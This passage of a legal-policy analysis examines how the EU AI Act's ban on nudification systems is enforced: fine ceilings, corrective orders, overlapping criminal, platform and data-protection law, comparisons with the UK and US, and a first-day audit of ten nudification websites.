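| €2 million (an SME) | €140,000 | The lower | €140,000 |

"Undertaking" probably means the whole corporate group. The Court of Justice read the word that way in *ILVA* (2025), a case about similar fines under the GDPR. Under that reading, if the company with a turnover of €2 million belonged to a group with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling would be €700 million. The company would also not qualify as an SME, because the EU's definition counts the staff and turnover of linked companies.

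The Digital Omnibus gave some relief to small mid-cap enterprises, which have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 staff. As Jarovsky points out, the lower figure applies to them if they fail to mark AI output, but not if they break the nudification ban. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can therefore be fined at most €3 million for unmarked images and €35 million for a banned system.

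The maximum fine rises sharply when a company outgrows the SME category. An SME with a turnover of €50 million can be fined up to €3.5 million, while a similar company that has just outgrown the category can be fined up to €35 million.

### What a small nudification business risks

Lakatos's estimate of up to $36 million a year for 85 nudification websites averages about $420,000 per site. The maximum fine for a business of that size is about $30,000, or about $2.5 million in total if all 85 sites received it. Individual sites differ widely from this average, and an operator that owns several would have a higher ceiling. A freelancer who earns €30,000 a year making fake nudes to order could be fined at most €2,100.

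A site in its first year has no turnover from the preceding financial year, so on a literal reading of Article 99, its maximum fine is zero. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, but the article contains no obvious one.

The relief in Article 99(6) makes sense for a three-person photo-editing start-up whose filter was too weak, since a fine of €35 million would bankrupt it. But it applies equally to a small site that advertises undressing women. An authority that proves intent can set a higher fine, but the fine still can't exceed 7% of the operator's annual revenue, so the operator might treat it as a business expense.

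Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on product checks, allows member states to let their authorities reclaim the full cost of a case, including testing (European Union, 2024, consolidated version). It does not tie these costs to turnover, so they could exceed the fine in a difficult investigation.

### How an authority sets the amount

The figures in Article 99 are ceilings, as Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses, and no fine is automatic. When authorities decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, Article 99(7) requires them to consider all the relevant circumstances, including, as appropriate:

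- how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much harm they suffered
- whether other authorities have already fined the operator for the same infringement, or for breaking other laws through the same conduct
- the operator's size, turnover and market share
- what the operator gained, or what losses it avoided
- how far it cooperated to put things right
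- how responsible it was, given the technical and organisational measures it had in place
- how the authority found out, and in particular whether the operator reported itself
- whether it acted intentionally or negligently
- what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected

Nearly all of these factors support a high fine for a purpose-built nudification site. For a general image generator, much depends on the provider's records. A company that tested its filters, reported a failure and helped victims get pictures removed could expect a far smaller fine than one that ignored complaints, even if both systems produced the same number of pictures.

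Authorities count the duration of an infringement from 2 December 2026, even for systems already on the market. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids retroactive punishment, so they can't use the ban to fine anyone for the Grok images of the previous winter.

### The role of national penalty laws

Under Article 99(1), each member state writes its own rules on penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Penalties may include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. Each state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. In some countries a court imposes the fine rather than the regulator, as already happens with GDPR fines in Denmark.

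The maximum fines are the same across the EU, but the penalties imposed below them can vary widely between countries. One country might issue a warning where another would fine a company close to the maximum. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted researchers' concern that the Act's largely decentralised system could lead to uneven enforcement.

National law could make the low cap on fines for small operators matter less. According to recital 15 of the European Union's amending regulation, the penalties that member states adopt under Article 99(1) may be criminal. A state could therefore make it a crime to intentionally run a nudification service, with a prison sentence that does not depend on turnover.

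### Daily payments and time limits

The AI Office, which supervises the providers of many large systems, can also impose periodic penalty payments. Unlike fines, which punish past infringements, these payments put pressure on a company that is still refusing to answer a formal request for information, submit to an inspection, carry out a corrective order or keep a binding commitment.

On the sensible reading of Article 75c, the limit is 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion has an average daily turnover of about €27.4 million, so it could owe up to €1.37 million a day, or about €41 million for a month's delay. The payments would take 511 days to reach €700 million, the highest fine it could face for the infringement itself. The article's clumsy wording could be misread as allowing 5% of annual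 turnover per day, which would take a company's entire yearly turnover in 20 days.

The AI Office can impose a separate fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover on a company that ignores an order or breaks a binding commitment. The fine for misleading answers can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For large companies, the limit in both cases is whichever figure is higher.

The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing infringement that period starts when the infringement ends. A provider that launched an unsafe image generator on 2 December 2026 and fixed it on 1 March 2028 could therefore be fined until about 1 March 2033. Once a decision is final, the AI Office has another five years to enforce it. The Commission still has to specify what interrupts these periods. National authorities follow their own countries' time limits.

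The five years seem not to start on launch day, because the safeguards standard includes a continuing duty to correct misuse. The AI Office could argue that a website keeps supplying an unsafe system for as long as it stays open. A provider might counter that it "placed" the system on the market only once, at launch.

### Punishment for the same conduct

A person who runs a nudification site may break both the AI Act and criminal law. Article 50 of the Charter protects people from being tried or punished twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). Recital 15 contains a reminder for member states to respect this principle when an AI Act penalty is criminal in nature and a criminal court can also punish the same conduct.

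A fine can count as criminal even if the law calls it administrative. *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023) concerned a €5 million fine that Italy's consumer authority imposed over manipulated diesel emissions. The Court of Justice held that a fine of this kind was criminal because it was severe and meant to punish. Italy could not maintain the fine if a German penalty for the same facts had become final first. By the same reasoning, a fine of up to 7% of turnover would very probably count as criminal.

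The protection applies only when both the person and the facts are the same. A company and its director are different persons, so a regulator could fine the company while a criminal court tried the director. Making one picture and offering a system to the public for a year are also different facts.

In *bpost* (2022), the Court accepted that two authorities may each impose a penalty on the same person for the same facts if the two laws have different aims, clear rules make the double penalty foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the total is not excessive. This matters most for a chatbot on a very large platform, where the Commission could bring cases under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

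An order to take a system offline is normally meant to stop harm rather than to punish, so an earlier conviction should not prevent an authority from issuing one.

### Orders to correct, withdraw or block

For victims, stopping the system usually matters more than the fine. Under Regulation 2019/1020, an authority that finds an infringement must require the operator to take proportionate corrective action by a set date. The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises. The main options are:

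- **Correction:** the operator makes the system comply, for example by adding a filter or switching off photo uploads until the filter works.
- **Withdrawal:** the operator stops supplying the system.
- **Recall:** the operator disables copies that customers already have, as far as it can.
- **Destruction:** the operator makes the system permanently unusable.

An order to correct the system suits a general image editor. Withdrawal fits a purpose-built nudification site better, because the site would have little left to offer after correction. Recall works for an app that has to connect to its maker's server, but not for an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

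If the operator does nothing, the authority must itself take the system off the market or restrict its supply, and inform the public.

The authority may restrict access to a website only if the system poses a serious risk and no other effective means can remove that risk. It must first demand that someone remove the relevant content from the site or display a warning. If nobody complies, it can require online service providers, such as internet access companies, to restrict access. Depending on national law, it may need a court's approval.

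A nudification site should meet the serious-risk test fairly easily, since recital 11 describes such systems as a "severe risk" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Blocking an entire model-sharing site because of a few bad tools would be much harder to justify, because the authority must act proportionately and respect freedom of expression.

The operator also has the right to a hearing, normally with at least ten working days to respond. An authority that wrote to a site on 2 December would usually have to wait until mid-December to issue an order. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the operator afterwards. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible, but the ordinary procedure could not have produced a block by then.

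### Operators with nothing in the EU

The ban also binds providers outside the EU, but an authority can't seize a bank account in another country on its own. Under Regulation 2019/1020, it can ask its counterpart in another member state to enforce a measure, though the counterpart can refuse on certain grounds. The article on these requests doesn't cover countries outside the EU, where courts are often unwilling to enforce another state's fines.

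Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI a total of about €90 million between 2022 and 2024, although it had no office in the EU. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had obeyed the original order. The Dutch authority then said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Such measures may be harder to apply to the many nudification sites that, unlike Clearview, are not known companies with named managers.

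The table shows what each sanction depends on.

| Sanction | What it depends on | Likely effect on an anonymous operator abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or daily payment | Money or property within an authority's reach | Very little, unless the operator holds funds in the EU |
| Order to correct or withdraw | The operator's willingness to obey | Very little |
| Removal from an app store | The store's cooperation or a valid order against it | Considerable for apps, none for websites |
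| Website restriction | Internet access companies or other online services in the EU | Fewer visitors, though some will get around the block |

Website restriction is therefore the most useful formal sanction against such an operator. The operator can move to a new address, and users can disguise their location, so authorities would have to keep updating the block. The block could still reduce use, since people who act on impulse may give up if a site doesn't load. Pressure on payment firms and search engines could also help by cutting off the operator's money and visitors without identifying anyone.

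A large provider that sells subscriptions across Europe, by contrast, usually has subsidiaries, bank accounts and business customers there, so it can't easily abandon the market to avoid a fine.

### No known fines so far

As of 5 December 2026, no fine under Article 5 appears to have become public, for either the new prohibitions or the older ones. Bureau of AI advises readers to distrust any claim that a particular company has paid one unless the claim cites a primary record. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, so official figures should eventually follow.

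The absence of fines is unsurprising. The Commission could enforce the older prohibitions only from 2 August 2026, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), and the new prohibitions had applied for three days.

If enforcement of the Digital Services Act is a guide, the first large fine could take years. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission issued its first fine under that law on 5 December 2025, about three years after the law entered into force. The case concerned breaches of transparency duties, such as X's misleading blue checkmarks. Deciding whether a chatbot's safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" is harder, so a case against a large provider may take at least as long. A national authority could probably prove a case much sooner against a site that openly advertises undressing people, because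 it would not have to assess the site's safeguards.

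## What other laws cover: making, sharing and removing the images

Authorities can use the AI Act to fine a nudification site or take it offline, but this does not remove the images its users have already saved or posted. Victims depend on criminal law, platform law, data protection law and civil claims to deal with those images.

Suppose a classmate uses a free website to turn a 19-year-old student's holiday photograph into a realistic nude, then posts the image on a large social network.

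| Target | Main law | What it offers the student | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website | AI Act, point (ba) | An authority can fine the provider and order it to stop | The operator may be anonymous and abroad |
| The classmate | National criminal law, with EU minimum rules due by June 2027 | Prosecution and compensation | The EU minimum does not cover making an image without sharing it |
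| The platform | Digital Services Act | The platform must deal with her report and reduce the wider risk | No fixed deadline for removal |
| The image | Removal orders, data protection law, court injunctions | Known copies come down | Other copies may stay online |

The AI Act does not bind the classmate, because it excludes private use. If the student were 17, though, the picture could count as CSAM, and making it could be a crime even if the classmate never showed it to anyone. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the EU's child abuse law overlaps with its newer law on violence against women in such cases.

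### What Directive (EU) 2024/1385 makes a crime

That newer law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024). Member states have until 14 June 2027 to write its offences into their own law. The directive binds Ireland, which chose to take part, but not Denmark.

Article 5 requires states to punish anyone who intentionally:

- makes images of a person's intimate parts or sexual activities accessible to the public online without that person's consent
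- produces or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public without consent
- threatens to do either of these to force someone to do something

The first two are offences only if they are likely to cause the person serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison, though a court can impose less. National law can treat the victim being a child, a former partner or a journalist as an aggravating circumstance. States must also punish people who help, such as a friend who knowingly runs the account that posts the picture.

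Unlike point (ba) of the AI Act, the directive allows for free expression and the arts. A satirist who publishes a photorealistic nude of a prime minister might therefore have a defence in criminal law, even though the AI Act bans the AI system that made the picture.

### Making an image without sharing it

The directive requires states to punish someone for producing a fake only if they "subsequently" make it public, so the classmate could keep the picture on a phone without committing an offence the directive covers.

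In *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, Fedorczyk calls this a serious gap because making the image already violates the victim's autonomy and dignity. Many women also know that anyone could do this to them at any time, and some may stay offline as a result.

The case for leaving private images out of these laws is that a picture nobody else sees resembles a private fantasy, and police could usually find it only by searching someone's devices. But a picture, unlike a fantasy, can leak, and if it was made on a website, the operator may keep a copy.

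Sharing an image does not always make it "accessible to the public", which recital 18 says depends on whether it can potentially reach "a number of persons". A chat with 200 students probably meets that test, but Fedorczyk doubts that sending the picture to one friend or a small group does. Sending it only to the student herself would not meet it either, but might fall under the directive's separate offence of cyber flashing. That offence covers sending someone an unsolicited image of genitals that is likely to cause serious psychological harm, and it does not specify whose genitals the image must show.

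Article 5 leaves two further gaps because, read literally, its first offence covers real images and its second covers fakes. The second seems to require the same person to make the fake and publish it, so a stranger who reposts the student's picture might not be covered. It also mentions only sexual activities, not intimate parts, so it would exclude the most basic product of a nudification site, a picture of someone standing naked and doing nothing sexual.

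Fedorczyk suggests reading the first offence as also covering fakes. This would solve the reposting problem and cover plain nudes, because the first offence mentions intimate parts. The reading has some support in Recital 19, which states that the offence should cover "all types of such material". National legislators could avoid the question by mentioning fake nudes explicitly.

### The serious-harm test

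The student would only have to prove that the publication was likely to cause her serious harm, not that it had already done so. A court can infer that likelihood from objective facts, such as how many people could see the picture and whether they knew her.

Fedorczyk objects that the test is either redundant or insulting, because it implies that some sexual deepfakes do no serious harm. It could also lead lawyers to question the victim about her private life, adding to her distress. The legislators explain in recital 18 that they wanted minimum rules for only the most serious forms of online violence. They had reason to be careful, because the EU's treaties allow common criminal rules of this kind only for particularly serious cross-border crime. Member states have no such limit, and the recital leaves them free to adopt stricter rules.

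### States that already go further

Since May 2024, France's criminal code has punished anyone who shows a sexual deepfake to the public "or to a third party" without the depicted person's consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the offender publishes it online. Sending the picture to one friend is an offence, and the prosecutor does not have to show that serious harm was likely.

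Dutch law makes it an offence to produce sexual images of someone without their consent. Fedorczyk reports that in November 2023 an Amsterdam court applied this offence to a deepfake for the first time and sentenced the man who had made and distributed the video to 180 hours of community service. Because the offence covers production, it could in principle also apply to someone who never shared the images.

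Italy's offence, in force since October 2025, is wider than the directive in that it covers any harmful AI fake, sexual or not, and does not require publication to a wide audience. It is narrower in requiring that the harm be "unjust" and that the fake be capable of misleading people about its authenticity. Fedorczyk criticises the second condition because an obvious fake can also humiliate someone. The law also does not cover making or possessing a fake.

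### Getting the picture removed

Article 23 of the directive requires states to ensure that such material is taken down promptly, and their authorities must be able to order hosting companies to remove it. If removal isn't feasible, the authorities can order other online services to block access to it. Investigators must be able to secure the evidence they need before the material is removed or blocked.

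These orders lapse if the criminal proceedings end without a finding that someone committed an offence. That makes sense if the picture turns out to be lawful, but it could also happen because the police never identify the person who posted it.

The student can report the picture to the platform without waiting for the police. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to let people report illegal content electronically. Her notice should explain why the picture is illegal and give its exact web address. The platform must make a timely, careful decision and tell her the result. If her notice shows that the picture is clearly illegal and the platform leaves it up, the platform can become liable for it. If the platform refuses to act, she can appeal, first to the platform and then to an independent dispute body.

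The Digital Services Act relies on other EU and national laws to define illegal content, so the new criminal offences should make such notices harder to reject. Even in a country that has not yet created these offences, the picture will usually violate data protection law or the student's right to her own image.

Platforms do not have to search everything their users post, so removing one copy may leave others online. But in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), a defamation case against Facebook, the Court of Justice held that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of illegal content, and in some circumstances equivalent versions too. An order binds only the host named in it, so the student would need a separate order for each site.

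### The Commission's case against X

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act also require very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had done this before it deployed Grok's functions in the EU (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). It also extended an older investigation into how X's algorithms recommend posts.

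In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its network. One report rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service.

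As of 3 December 2026, the Commission's case against X over Grok was still open, and the Commission does not appear to have published any preliminary findings. That day, it announced preliminary findings against Meta in a case about fraudulent advertisements, which had taken two years and seven months to reach this stage (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in about August 2028. They could come sooner, since the Commission published preliminary findings in its first case against X after seven months.

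After that stage, a company can see the file and reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

In July the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches that led to the company's €120 million fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). This decision concerns that first case, not Grok.

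### Data protection and image rights

People keep their remedies under national law for protecting their image, privacy and dignity, according to recital 16 of the European Union's amending regulation. Many countries let people object if someone publishes a recognisable picture of them without permission. The student could ask a civil court to order the classmate to delete the picture and pay damages. She would first need to know who had posted it, and she might have to pay a lawyer in advance. The directive helps with costs if there is a prosecution, because it requires states to let victims obtain compensation in the criminal proceedings where appropriate.

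The GDPR applies because a picture of an identifiable person is personal data even if the picture is fake. The website needs a legal basis to process the student's photograph, and it is hard to see what that basis could be.

The student can ask the website and the platform to erase the picture, and they normally have a month to respond. She can also complain to a data protection authority for free. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that people can claim compensation under the GDPR for non-material harm, such as distress, without showing that the harm reached a certain level of seriousness. She must still prove some actual harm, but the threshold is lower than for the criminal offence in the directive.

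The classmate may also be liable under the GDPR. Its exception for household activities probably covers making the picture at home, but under the *Lindqvist* ruling it does not cover publishing the picture on the open internet.

A more recent judgment, *Russmedia* (2025), could matter even more for platforms. It concerned a fake advertisement that used a woman's photographs and presented her as offering sexual services. The Court held that the online marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, the marketplace should have checked whether the advertisement contained sensitive data and, if so, whether the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent. The rules that protect hosts did not exempt it from this duty. If the same reasoning applies to social networks, they may have to check some sexual images before anyone reports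 them. That would be a huge task for a service with millions of posts a day, and a court might well limit the ruling to marketplaces.

Data protection authorities can also act without a claim from a victim. Ireland's authority opened an inquiry into X over the Grok images in February 2026.

### What marking can and cannot do

The AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content has covered older generative systems as well as new ones since the day the ban began. Jarovsky quotes the requirements that the marks be machine-readable and that the technique be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing.

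A mark could help the student prove within seconds that the picture is fake, though it would not make the picture less humiliating. The absence of a mark would not prove that the picture is genuine, because a nudification site that ignores the ban will probably ignore the marking duty too, and a screenshot can destroy some kinds of mark.

Fedorczyk doubts that disclosure rules will deter the makers of sexual deepfakes, partly because users want pictures that look authentic. Visible labels could even help an offender in Italy, where the offence requires that the fake be capable of misleading people. Someone who had written "AI" across the picture could argue that it misled nobody.

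The Act's separate duty to disclose deepfakes does not reach the classmate, who was acting privately.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The three legal systems began by regulating different things. The EU now bans the tools but has no common offence of making a fake. In England and Wales, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since February 2026, even if nobody shares it. US federal law concentrates on publication and removal.

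| | EU | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification tools | Banned since 2 December 2026 | The government announced a criminal offence in December 2025 | No specific ban |
| Making a fake of an adult | Depends on the member state | Criminal offence | No specific offence |
| Publishing it | Common minimum offence due by June 2027 | Criminal offence | Criminal offence since May 2025 |
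| Removal by platforms | Timely action after a notice | Duties under the Online Safety Act | Within 48 hours of a valid request |

The British offence is meant to punish people who create or supply nudification tools. It could therefore apply to a hobbyist who gives a tool away, whom the EU ban may not cover. The government chose to introduce the offence through the Crime and Policing Bill, which Parliament was still debating in early 2026.

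Britain also regulates platforms. In January its regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X over Grok. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

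A 48-hour limit is much easier for a victim to rely on than "timely" action. But it also gives a platform a reason to delete a lawful picture instead of checking it, and the Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, has no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would also introduce a 48-hour limit.

The federal Act leaves the tools alone. Minnesota tried to fill that gap, but its law is on hold while xAI's appeal continues.

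### Gaps that remain in Europe

Fedorczyk pointed out that the AI Act relied on transparency rules alone for sexual deepfakes of adults, a gap the ban has since closed. Fedorczyk traced the problem to the fact that criminal law, which dealt with offenders, and technology law, which dealt with products, had developed separately. The two now at least use similar concepts of intimate parts and sexually explicit activities.

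National legislators can close several other gaps before June 2027. They can make it an offence to create a fake, to share one with a single person or to repost one, and they can drop the serious-harm test. Fedorczyk urges them to adopt stricter rules than the directive requires. If only some do, the student's rights will depend on where she lives. Denmark can make its own choice entirely. The Commission does not have to evaluate the directive, including whether it needs new offences, until after member states report to it in June 2032.

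The revised child abuse directive should add an offence of adapting AI systems to produce CSAM. The EU has not yet agreed on an equivalent offence for images of adults.

Point (ba) does not cover pictures that show a real woman in a bikini or underwear, and the directive's offences cover them only if they show sexual activity. The woman can still use data protection law and her image rights, but she usually has to take action herself.

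Vergnolle raises a more basic objection, asking whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the ones it had. According to internal documents cited in the article, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The Digital Services Act already required X to deal with that kind of risk, but the Commission has not reached a decision ten months after the investigation began.

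That argument is strong for Grok but weaker for the free website in the student's case. The website is not a very large platform, so the risk duties do not apply to it. If it only makes pictures and sends them back to the user, there may be no public post to report. The GDPR applied to the site before the ban, but a data protection authority would have had to build a case around how it processed photographs. Under the AI Act, an authority can now act against the site because it offers nudification.

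## The first days of the ban: a test of ten websites and the reactions

On the morning of 2 December 2026, when the ban began to apply, nine of the ten most visited nudification websites still opened in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis and the researcher Benjamin Shultz checked them for Indicator, which published the results the same day. Going by estimates from the web-analytics firm Similarweb, the sites had more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. That is about one visit in six, or some 200,000 a day from the EU. (One person can make many visits, so these figures are not comparable with the 40.1 million monthly visitors that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted across 181 sites.)

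### An invented person in the test picture

The sites advertise that they can remove clothes from people in uploaded photographs. Many also turn a photograph into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts and poses. Mantzarlis and Shultz did not want to do this to a real person without consent, so they uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture. None of the ten sites rejected the picture for its content. Eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude for free.

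The two sites that did not start presumably required payment first. The test covered all ten sites, including the one that no longer opened in Germany and Italy, so the researchers probably tested it earlier or from another country.

The sites' main precaution is to make users confirm, through a tick box or a pop-up warning, that they have consent. According to a press release from the Green members Lena Schilling and Kim van Sparrentak, Grüne (2026), nine of the ten mention consent only in their terms of use. The release gives the number of free nudes as five, but Indicator's figure of six is better to use because Indicator ran the test.

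The researchers were not neutral about the ban. According to an author's note in a newsletter of the European Digital Media Observatory, Shultz holds a fellowship at Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank that also published the analysis and had called for full enforcement in October. NewsIreland.EU reported that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the research. These ties don't affect whether a website opens or produces a nude image, and anyone with a browser could have checked that day whether the sites opened.

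### What the free nudes prove

The person in the test picture does not exist, so the nudes were not prohibited material under point (ba), which covers only identifiable people. A person who does not exist also cannot consent, so the six sites that produced a nude had no working consent check for this picture.

An operator could reply that its software had recognised the picture as artificial and skipped the check. That's far-fetched for a site whose only visible precaution is a tick box, but the test can't rule it out. The evidence is also weaker for the four sites that didn't show a nude image for free, since they could in theory check the person's identity after payment.

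Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest two ways for regulators to settle such doubts. Authorities could get full access to how the sites process uploaded pictures, or the law could protect testers who use real photographs that people have donated for the purpose. The second method would be a much cleaner test, because a site that undressed a donor without contacting them could not claim to have noticed that the picture was artificial. But donors would risk the operator keeping their photographs and the nudes.

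An authority may not need such a test for most of these sites, because their advertising is strong evidence that they exist to make prohibited material. The operators will presumably say their service is for consensual pictures. The free nudes are most useful against that defence, because recital 12 requires such a service to collect and demonstrate consent reliably.

### Too early to measure the effect

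The audit is a good record of the starting point, but it can't show whether the ban works. The October traffic predates the ban, and by the first morning no authority had had time to complete an ordinary procedure against a site. The researchers also checked access from only two of the 27 member states. The ten sites were the most visited, so smaller sites may do better or worse.

A repeat of the audit in a few months would be more informative, provided it covered more than the same ten addresses. An operator can move to a new address and keep its visitors, so traffic to the old address could fall to zero without any drop in use. The EU's share of visits would be a better measure than total traffic, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to EU law. If that share dropped from one in six to one in 20 while traffic from the rest of the world stayed level, the most likely cause would be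 the ban or its enforcement.

Even that share could mislead, because people in the EU who visit the sites through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, would be missing from the European figures. A sudden rise in visits from a few countries outside the EU would be a warning sign of this.

### The Commission's first step

The European Commission's press release of 2 December did not mention the audit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, justified targeting the tools by saying it was "not nearly enough" to take content down after the harm was done or to disclose that it was artificial. If providers did too little, the Commission would "not hesitate to hold them to account".

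The European Commission's first formal step, however, targeted the companies that lead users to nudification apps. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

The Commission can send a request for information under the Digital Services Act without suspecting a particular breach. But a company that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, and the answers can lead to a formal investigation.

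The emphasis on app stores is open to question. The Commission described them as often the main way users reach nudification apps, but Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, had found no apps in either store made specifically to create nudes. It concluded that the stores had apparently succeeded in keeping them out. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's searches in June 2026 also found none. The stores probably still carry a larger group of face-swap and photo-editing apps that can produce nudes but do not advertise it. Those are harder for a store to spot, so the stores' answers will be most useful if they explain how the stores test for this.

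Members of the public can also complain through an online tool the Commission has opened for AI systems that its AI Office supervises. National authorities probably supervise most of the ten websites, so complaints about those sites should go to them. The Commission added that people and organisations can enforce the bans directly in court. This could help where a national authority is missing or slow, but a claimant would still have to find out who runs the site.

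### One site that went offline

NewsIreland.EU reported that one of the ten sites, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. It gave no reason. The operator may have closed the site because of the ban, but the site may also have had a technical fault or moved to a new address.

If the ban was the reason, the site's choice of Estonian law may explain why it went first. Estonia is in the EU, and an operator with a company or bank account there has more to lose than an anonymous one overseas. One site is too few to establish a pattern, but it would be worth checking whether others with EU ties follow.

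NewsIreland.EU also asked the AI Office of Ireland for comment. It expected that office to play a leading role in enforcement, since Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland. That expectation is probably too high, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises many of the largest providers' AI systems. The Irish office is more likely to deal with smaller providers.

### Reactions in Parliament

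Schilling, who has been a target of deepfakes, told reporters that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras". Schilling said that the Commission had promised enforcement from the first day and that the sites should go offline at once. Schilling also blamed the Austrian government for having nobody in place to supervise the ban.

The ordinary procedure does not allow the immediate closure that critics demanded, because an operator normally has the right to reply first. But the criticism is partly fair. These sites had advertised openly for months, so an authority could have spent the autumn recording what they offered and preparing its letters. It could then have started proceedings on 2 December and used the shorter urgent procedure where the danger justified it.

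Van Sparrentak put more emphasis on the role of large companies. Van Sparrentak said that fining the people behind the apps was not enough, because Meta earned money from the apps' advertisements, app stores carried the apps, and a single question to Google or a chatbot could produce a list of them. The 81 members who signed the two Greens' letter had already asked for investigations into Meta, according to a November press release (Grüne, 2026).

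Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told Euronews in May, before the ban applied, that people had perceived a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and saw the Digital Omnibus as an opportunity to address it. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credited him with spearheading the measure. His view is compatible with that of the Greens, since a law can cover deepfakes and still have gaps in its enforcement.

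### Charities, companies and commentators

Child-protection organisations had welcomed the ban while asking for more. When negotiators agreed on it in May, Fabiola Bas Palomares, in *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*, called it a critical first step but "only half of the work". Bas Palomares works on technology policy for Child Helpline International, a network of children's helplines. The network wants effective enforcement in the EU and similar bans elsewhere, which makes sense because the trade can move to another country within hours. INHOPE, the association of hotlines, also expects the ban's effect to depend on enforcement.

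Children can be users of these tools as well as victims. Of the 181 websites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, 163 appeared to be accessible from the UK on 1 April 2026, and only two of those had measures to verify that users were over 18. Without age checks, little prevents a schoolchild from making a fake nude of a classmate, though adding them would not make a nudification site lawful under the EU ban.

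The companies' position is less clear. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blamed the Grok images on the people who typed the prompts. The tick boxes on the ten sites also place responsibility on users, by treating their promise to behave as sufficient. The ban rejects this approach for AI systems that make this material easily, so providers can no longer rely on a user's promise alone. Holding users responsible can still be reasonable for other products, since nobody expects a camera maker to answer for every photograph.

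Several commentators thought the ban would have limited effect. The Irish Times' *EU ban on nudification apps is a victory of sorts* (2026) added in its headline that "the war is far from over", and Euronews' *How effective will the EU's 'nudification' ban actually be?* (2026) asked whether it was "a first step or a cure-all". Köver wrote that the ban should end such images "at least in theory", and asked how much a rule can do when providers can keep operating in remote corners of the internet.

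The Italian columnist Cavalli (2026), in *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo*, called the ban lame from birth. Cavalli objected that nine of the sites were still open and that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, appoints the director of the agency that must enforce the ban. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently, and a political appointment is a legitimate worry if the agency ever has to investigate, for example, fake nudes made by a party's campaign staff. It probably matters less for anonymous websites, which have no obvious political connections. Shortages of staff and money are likely to limit enforcement against those sites more.

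### Why campaigners look to Google, Cloudflare and Visa

The operators of nudification sites are often anonymous and outside the EU, but they depend on large, identifiable companies that operate in the EU. According to Grüne, all ten sites in the audit use Cloudflare, eight let people sign in with a Google account, and at least five accept payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. The argument is that if those companies withdrew their services, a site could lose visitors and income without anyone having to find its owner.

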